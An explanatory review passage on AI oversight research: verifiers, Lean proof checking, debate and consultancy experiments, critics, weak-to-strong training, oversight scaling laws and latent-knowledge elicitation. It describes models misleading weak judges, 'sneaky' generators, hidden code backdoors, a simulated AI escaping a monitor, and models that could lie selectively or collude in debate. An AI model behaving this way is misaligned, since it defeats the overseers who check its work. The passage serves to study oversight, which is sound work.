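| One solution, no choice | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Answer voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Votes weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |

On the AIME problems, picking the solution with the highest verifier score was clearly worse than ignoring the verifier and choosing the most common answer. With 32 solutions, there is a good chance that a wrong one gets a very high score. Weighting the votes by verifier score reduces this problem, because a wrong answer then needs both high scores and several solutions that agree on it to win.

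Verification by reasoning did perform better once the compute budget exceeded roughly what it takes to generate 35 solutions, since by then more solutions added little. The factor of 8 therefore depends on the task, the models and how much compute the developer has already used to generate candidates. It also applies only to problems with short final answers. Two proofs or two large programs are almost never identical, so a developer can't count matching answers and has to judge them some other way.

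*Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) found a similar pattern when testing reward models as verifiers on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions. General-purpose verifiers beat answer voting by about 1.4% on average for the smallest generator (3 billion parameters) and gave no benefit for larger ones. Verifiers with 70 billion parameters or more did better, but their advantage also shrank as the generator improved.

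The exception was a set of questions with 32 answer options, where votes are split among many answers. On these questions, the best method beat voting by 12% even with the largest generator. Accuracy was only about 20%, so the improvement was roughly two percentage points.

### How a proof checker reaches its verdict

The experiments so far all use verifiers that sometimes accept wrong answers. A proof checker for mathematics is much closer to a sound verifier. In Lean, the most widely used proof checker in recent AI work, a theorem's statement describes what would count as its proof, and a proof is an object that must fit that description. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

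Suppose someone offers a proof of B that applies such a function to another proof. Lean's kernel checks it as follows.

1. It looks up what the function requires and finds that it needs a proof of A.
2. It works out what the supplied proof actually proves.
3. If that is A, it concludes that the result proves B. If it is anything else, it rejects the proof.
4. It compares B with the theorem as stated.

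Real proofs contain an enormous number of such steps, built from a few basic rules. The kernel doesn't search for proofs or check whether an argument looks plausible, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof. However many proofs a generator samples, the kernel's false-accept rate stays essentially zero.

Someone who relies on the verdict still has to check what the proof assumes. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author can add others or use a placeholder for a missing proof. A command lists every axiom behind a theorem and shows whether any placeholders remain. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel, since fixed, that could make a false theorem look checked. It recommends inspecting the list of axioms and running independent kernels.

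### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Anthropic used Lean to check Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into peer review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. The proof published in 1995 is 129 pages long.

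Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of the theorem's proof into Lean in 11 days. The agents generated about six billion tokens and wrote 13 million lines. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The work succeeded after they moved to a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that each agent can pick a statement to prove without knowing the rest. A researcher occasionally told the agents which part to do next.

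The finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records. A separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one already in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, accepted that the proof establishes the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone.

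Nobody had to read the 13 million lines to reach that conclusion. The final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a person can read it in a few seconds. To prove it, the agents also had to define much more complicated objects, and they could in principle have defined one of them in an unusual way. The theorem would still hold, because the kernel confirms that the whole chain of reasoning leads to the right final statement. But people who reuse an intermediate theorem need to check its definitions themselves, because a theorem named after a famous result might rest on a slightly different definition.

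### Manuscripts with and without a checked proof

OpenAI has published mathematics with varying amounts of checking. In August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from a version of its Astra model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

The next release, on October 6, was far larger. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says that those without one could contain errors and promises to record any corrections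 as new versions. It plans to add more Lean proofs as they become available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Readers therefore have good reason to trust the manuscripts with Lean proofs more than those without. To verify a result with a Lean proof, a reader only has to check its axioms and read its formal statement. For the other results, the reader depends on whatever informal checks the model and the company applied. If the model correctly solved only a small share of the 4,000 problems, even a low false-accept rate could leave many wrong proofs among the accepted ones.

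The manuscripts include claims about some well-known problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that mathematicians had not confirmed these results at the time of release, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Expert review of a major result can take months or years, so probably only formal checking can keep up with this rate of production.

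### Whether the statement says what was meant

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended claim. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents could compare their statement with one that mathematicians had already written and examined. A new result has no such statement to compare against, and often the same model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof.

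Small slips can change what a formal statement means. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, so the kernel will accept a valid but uninformative proof. A generator that searches for anything the kernel accepts will tend to find these flawed statements, since they are often easier to prove than the intended ones.

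Compute can help expose these slips. A model can try to prove that the assumptions are contradictory, derive consequences that experts already know to be true or false, or independently write a second version of the statement and try to prove the two equivalent. Failing to find a problem this way doesn't establish that the statement is right, because a model can still prove the two versions equivalent if both contain the same misunderstanding.

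Formal verification of software has the same gap. For the leap-year function, a programmer could specify that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except for century years not divisible by 400, and then prove that the program follows this rule for every possible year. Testing selected years could not give that assurance. But a historian who uses the program to date a document from 1500 may still get a wrong answer. The proof is correct, but the specification describes the Gregorian calendar, and Europe still used the Julian calendar, in which 1500 was a leap year.

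People have so far formally verified software such as cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes. These have unusually clear specifications. A compiler should produce a program that behaves like the source code, and an encryption routine should compute a particular mathematical function. If models make such proofs much easier to write, developers could verify much more of the software around an AI system, such as the code that controls which files an agent may open.

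Most of what people mean by a safe model has no formal specification. Nobody has formally defined misleading advice, or a research plan that does more harm than good. A language model is a mathematical function, so it is possible in principle to prove things about its outputs, such as that it never produces a certain string of characters. But the model could still express the same harmful content in other words, and a longer list of forbidden strings wouldn't define harm. More compute can help find proofs of statements that people already know how to write, but someone first has to specify what the system should do. For most of the behaviour that matters to safety, the only available verifiers are people and models that judge by reading.

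## Experiments with overseers weaker than the model

To measure how well people and models judge work beyond their own ability, researchers have to simulate that situation. They pick questions whose answers they know and an overseer who can't answer them reliably. The overseer reaches a verdict with help from a more capable model, and the researchers score the verdict against the answers they withheld.

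Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the overseers' and the experts'. In her example, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Clinicians check the result only after the non-experts believe they have succeeded. The goal is an oversight method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could do this final check on a model that knows more than every expert.

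### People working with a model they can't fully trust

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the idea in 2022, in a simplified form. Answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

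| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did about ten points better than the model alone, but well short of the experts. These participants were also overconfident. When the vote's confidence was 99%, the highest possible, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers would not have that help. The results also exclude one participant from each group who did far better than the others without the model.

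Part of the gain may have required no skill in judging the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants were less likely to be right when a conversation went beyond one turn. It suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 60% right, both on those questions and on the others. Together they would get 72% right, because the model adds 60% of the remaining 70%. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person does.

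To test judgement without that advantage, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Alone, the participants got 55% right, barely better than guessing. After talking with GPT-3.5, they got 71% right. Each participant had four questions, and GPT-3.5's first answer was right on three of them, so participants would have scored 75% by always accepting it.

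Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but these participants were more accurate than the other half on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers by researching online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

An oversight method therefore has to beat deference to be worth using, and deference becomes harder to beat as models improve. Among 100 answers with 25 errors, a reviewer who catches ten errors and overturns five right answers does better than deference. If the model makes only five errors, a reviewer who still overturns five right answers can at best match deference.

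### Debate compared with a single adviser

The theorems on debate assume perfect play, so we need experiments to find out whether judges are more accurate after hearing real debaters argue for opposite answers. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assign. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser has an accuracy of 50%.

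In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges answered QuALITY questions without seeing the story. The debaters and advisers, many of them from New York University's debate team, had the full text and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and adviser, and tested both human and language-model judges. The first two rows of the table come from the 2023 experiment and the last two from the 2024 one.

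| Judges and debaters | Debate | Consultancy | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human debaters | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Human judges, GPT-4 debaters | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Human judges, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Model judges, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Judges in the 2023 experiment would probably have been right about half the time without help, since before 91% of the debates they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The ten-point advantage of human debate over consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The team also added consultancy partway through the experiment, so the two conditions are not perfectly matched.

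Debate did not help when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new evidence per round as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate. Consultancy worked better with GPT-4 than with people because GPT-4's dishonest advice was easy to recognise. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

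Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by sampling several arguments and having another model choose the most convincing. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. More persuasive advisers, by contrast, made judges less accurate. The debate result is encouraging evidence for using debate in training, where the reward would also favour persuasion. Letting human judges question the debaters after each round did not improve the judges' accuracy.

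A judge who can't see a story can recover much of the missing information from a few good quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. But many of the gaps between an overseer and a very capable model will be in reasoning or background knowledge, which quotations can't supply.

### When the judge has the same information

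*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks. In three of them, the experimenters hid an article from the judge. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was lower ability. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as debater and consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

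Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was also more accurate with debate than without help. But every judge was most accurate when it could read the article.

Debate's advantage over unaided answering mostly disappeared on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with a debate than without one. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, and asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict tended to lower accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers have trained these models to answer questions directly and that judges trained on debates might do better.

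The researchers also tested what happens when the adviser picks the answer it believes, which is closer to how people use models. The judge was then about equally likely to agree whether the adviser was right or wrong. Its approval was therefore weak evidence that an answer was correct, and rewarding a model for that approval would reinforce the model's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

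Overall accuracy can hide this improvement. On the text questions without a hidden article, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, so losing one point of accuracy on the questions the adviser got right cancels a gain of about five points on those it got wrong. Someone who needs the best single answer might prefer the adviser, but the debate is more useful to an overseer trying to catch errors.

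*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with both consultancy and judging the answer alone, in domains with checkable answers. It notes that consultancy can be an artificially weak comparison when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records judges' beliefs before and after a debate, which separates the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human judges improved after debates but not after consultancy, where their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The results for model judges were inconsistent, so using a newer judge is evidently not enough to make debate reliable. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

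### Trained critics and answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train a model solely to point out flaws for the judge, as an opponent does in a debate. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained such critics at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The training data came from contractors, who inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each bug as if they had found it in review. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

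The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. But a reviewer who relies on the critic's list may never look for bugs the critic missed.

Another approach is to train the generator to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this using school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They then rewarded a "helpful" generator for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" generator for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process over several rounds.

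As training progressed, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful generator's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky one's. The helpful generator wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to reach the right answer.

That trade can still be worthwhile. Suppose one model solves 80 problems out of 100 correctly and readers catch half of its errors, while a clearer model solves 70 correctly and readers catch 90% of its errors. If readers accept every correct solution, 89% of the first model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 96% of the second's. The clearer model is the better choice when a wrong answer does much more damage than no answer. The experiment also shows that similar training can produce a model that is better at misleading readers, so the benefit depends on knowing which solutions are correct when assigning rewards.

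### Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Debates and critiques try to improve the overseer's verdict. Weak-to-strong generalization asks how much a strong model can learn from verdicts that stay poor. Burns and colleagues (2023), in the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the supervisor. It labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those labels. They compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels, which serves as a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

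PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy on new examples. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 78%, then PGR is 18/30, or 60%. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that lost nothing from the bad labels would score 100%.

Models trained on labels from weaker models consistently outperformed those weaker models. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also encouraged confident predictions, even where they disagreed with the labels. Training on the labels alone produced a much smaller improvement over the weaker model. Burns and colleagues concluded that methods like RLHF may work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements.

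A student can outperform its supervisor because it already has most of the relevant knowledge and the labels only need to indicate the task. Random mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out, but systematic ones are harder to ignore because they look like part of the task. If a supervisor always marks 1900 as a leap year, a student that learns to predict the supervisor's labels will get 1900 wrong even if it knows the century rule.

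In the example above, a student with a PGR of 60% still makes 22 errors per 100 answers, more than twice as many as the ceiling model. PGR is also very noisy when the supervisor and ceiling have similar scores. If they score 88% and 90%, a measurement error of one percentage point in the student's score changes PGR by 50 points. Researchers can calculate PGR automatically from three test scores, which makes it a convenient target for AI agents doing alignment research. But the ceiling and the test scores both require correct labels, so researchers can't calculate PGR for tasks where only weak supervision exists.

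### How the odds change with the capability gap

Most of these experiments compare only a few models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes with the size of the gap. They used Elo ratings, which originated in chess. If the overseer has rating G in a particular game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

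1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

They had many models play four games against each other:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct answer after hearing two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it.
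- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, measured by Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers.

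The lines differ a lot between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained almost nothing. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot, which makes this result less worrying.

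The fitted lines imply that an overseer facing an opponent 400 points above it in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's higher estimated rate is misleading because it is barely above the 50% a judge would achieve by picking answers at random, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

These figures already include the benefit of nesting, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the overseer has a 600-point Elo advantage in a game when both sides have equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating. Against an opponent 1,000 points more capable, the overseer is 400 points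 behind and wins 9% of the time. With five steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, so all five succeed 62% of the time.

Nesting helps here because the game favours the overseer. If the two sides were evenly matched at equal ability, the direct attempt would have a 0.3% chance of success, and splitting it into steps would lower the chance further. Real oversight might be closer to either case, so anyone who wants to rely on nesting first has to measure how much a particular task favours each side.

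The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that passes oversight is a trustworthy overseer. If a deceptive model passes the second step, the third step has a compromised overseer, and a blind spot shared by successive models could make them all fail together. The fitted lines assume that skill in each game keeps rising steadily with general ability. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, not whole chains, and they prompted models to act as adversaries instead of training them to do so. The estimates are useful for comparing kinds of oversight, but they are poor evidence about the probability of losing control of an AI system.

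### Dividing a review among several judges

A verifier can also be too weak because it has too much to check at once. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, compared a single judge that assesses a long list of requirements with a panel of copies that each see the whole piece of work but assess only a few requirements. The single judge gets as much computation as the whole panel, so any difference comes from how the requirements are divided.

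One test used an attempt to replicate a research paper. Experts had graded the attempt on 116 criteria, and the table shows how well Claude Opus 4.8's grades agreed with theirs. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| How the judge reviewed 116 criteria | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All in one call | 0.60 |
| All in one call, with the panel's full budget | 0.60 |
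| Divided among several calls | 0.79 |

The additional computation did not help the single judge. When Akinwande and colleagues had overloaded judges report what they had checked, their reports listed about three quarters or more of the decisions as unchecked. Dividing the review can partly make up for a weaker model. A panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges reached a kappa of 0.75, the same as the more capable Opus 4.6 with the full budget in a single call. The groups of criteria did not need to be very small. In one test, judging 32 criteria per call gave better agreement than judging one per call and used about one twenty-third of the input.

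The gains were smaller elsewhere. On legal documents graded by lawyers, dividing the review raised Opus 4.8's kappa from 0.61 to 0.66. On clinical trials with 22 questions each, it helped the weakest judge but not the stronger ones, which could apparently handle all the questions at once. It also didn't help with software patches that a judge could check by reading them one by one.

Overload also makes a judge easier to fool. Akinwande and colleagues had a model write eight reports on the same unchanged work, each arguing that the work met every criterion, and submitted the one the judge rated most favourably. On one replication attempt, this raised the single judge's false-accept rate from 8% to 30%, while the divided panel accepted only 4% of the unmet criteria. Dividing the work helped most on that attempt. Across all four attempts, it reduced the false-accept rate by an average of nine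 percentage points. With code, where a judge can usually check each claim against a small part of the program, the reduction was only a few points.

Dividing a review into groups of criteria does not stop an adversary that finds a persuasive argument for each criterion separately. In tests, the divided review withstood such attacks when each group also included an opposing argument. Debate and division therefore seem to address different weaknesses, since an opponent can contest a misleading argument and a shorter list leaves the judge enough attention to notice it.

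### Overseers that really are outmatched

The experimenters in all of these studies understood the stories and the mathematics even when their judges did not, and they could recognise an argument that had misled a judge. If a model were more capable than every available expert, a judge might not be able to follow the arguments at all. Kenton and colleagues call this a key uncertainty. In their experiment, judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the models tested were well below that level and the trend may not continue.

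The dishonest participants were also playing an assigned role. Developers had trained most of the models to be honest and helpful, which may make them worse at defending a false answer than a model with its own reasons to mislead. GPT-4 advisers fooled judges 13% of the time and human advisers 40%, which shows how much an adviser's skill at lying can matter.

A model with its own aims could also choose when to deceive, whereas the experiments assign a fixed share of wrong answers. It could be honest on thousands of questions and lie on one where the judge is weak. In a debate, two such models might cooperate against the judge.

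Nearly all the debate results come from models prompted to debate, not trained to win, and training might still produce better dishonest strategies. Kenton and colleagues think the full test of debate is to train debaters on the judge's verdicts and check whether the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task both improve.

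## Experiments on getting models to report what they know

Debate, critics and divided reviews all help an overseer find flaws. Once a model is far more capable than everyone who could check its work, it may be the only one that knows about a flaw. While writing a large program, for instance, it might work out that one component will corrupt data under heavy load, even though every test passes and no reviewer could trace the problem. If the model reports the flaw, nobody else has to find it. Getting models to report what they know could therefore become more useful as they improve, because better models know more about the weaknesses of their own work. But an overseer who can't find the flaw also can't easily tell whether the model has left something out.

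### The diamond in the vault

Latent knowledge is information that a model's internal computation represents but its answers don't reveal. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault to explain the problem of eliciting this knowledge. The AI's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones.

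Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, which would make tampering harder. But a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera, and the owner would be using them to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. The researchers would prefer to train a "reporter", an extra output attached to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

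At least two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in that training. A direct translator extracts the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops a thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
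| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two rows with confidence, so the training data can't distinguish between the two reporters. Training with more compute doesn't help, because both already fit every label. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

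Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, and count a method as failing if they can describe any plausible situation in which it goes wrong. Their argument therefore shows that this training offers no guarantee, but experiments are needed to find out whether real training would produce a human simulator.

### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's answers by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Training a probe normally requires labelled examples, but *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train one without labels.

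Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

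Across five models and ten datasets, CCS probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The test most relevant to oversight placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probes still scored 83.8%, so the model's internal states still contained information that its answers no longer reflected. Most of the other models were not misled, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

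Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the feature is present and does the reverse when it is absent. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they tested this with movie reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative.

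They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many instead learned to distinguish the two added words. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompts described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts that attitude affected.

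Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character believes. This resembles the human simulator problem, in which the simulated character is the overseer. The CCS condition also seems to contribute little, because a standard statistical method that ignores it is about 97–98% as effective on the original tests. CCS may have succeeded on those tests largely because truth was the most prominent difference between the paired statements.

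### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across many questions at once. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a whole dataset and then trains the model on those labels. It scores a set of labels D by

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each label in D after seeing all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), the search could end up giving every example the same label.

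Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and has the model label it in light of the existing labels.
3. It repairs any contradictions by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the best.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but becomes stricter as the search goes on.

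The method can also revisit earlier labels, so it recovers fairly well even when all the initial labels are wrong. The table shows accuracy on three tasks: judging solutions to school mathematics problems, judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

| Method | Mathematics | Misconceptions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
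| Training on ICM's labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Training on correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Training on crowd workers' labels | – | – | 65.5% |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

Training with ICM works almost as well as training on correct labels. Its advantage over training on crowd workers' labels is harder to interpret, because the test labels for helpfulness are the majority vote of four people. Training with ICM predicted that vote better than training on one person's label per example.

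In a test closer to the oversight problem, the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60% right, while ICM got 80%, matching training on correct labels, so the method was clearly doing more than reproducing human judgments. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model produced these scores, so they don't directly measure whether the assistant was more truthful or safer.

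ICM can only elicit a concept that is already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. That failure is easy to notice because the labels don't match what the developers wanted. A consistent error would be harder to notice. A model that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will label 1800, 1900 and 2100 as leap years, and each label makes the others more probable. ICM cannot detect the error, and running it longer would probably make the labels more consistently wrong.

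*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why methods like ICM and debate can improve accuracy without new labels. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and shows that maximising it amounts to choosing the behaviour with the shortest description, using the pretrained model as the code. This discourages overfitting, much as preferring simple curves does in statistics. The paper concludes that pretrained models are the best starting point available in practice because they have learned from the most data. These models can still contain errors, though, and maximising coherence favours whatever behaviour the pretrained model assigns high probability.

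### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Training can also discourage a model from reporting what it doesn't know. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this happens whenever grading gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

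Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 76 on average and gives 24 wrong answers. If it admits ignorance on all 30, it gives no wrong answers but scores only 70, so both training and leaderboards favour guessing. If each wrong answer instead loses one mark, guessing scores 52 on average and admitting ignorance still scores 70.

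If a wrong answer loses k marks, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). A developer who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure can therefore deduct three marks.

This works only if the verifier rejects wrong answers. If it accepts half of them, a wrong answer loses one mark on average instead of three, and guessing raises the model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the verifier accepts more than 75% of them, even wrong answers gain marks on average, so the model maximizes its score by never admitting ignorance. On mathematics problems, one of the judges described earlier accepted 83% of a strong model's wrong answers.

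### Rewarding an honest confession

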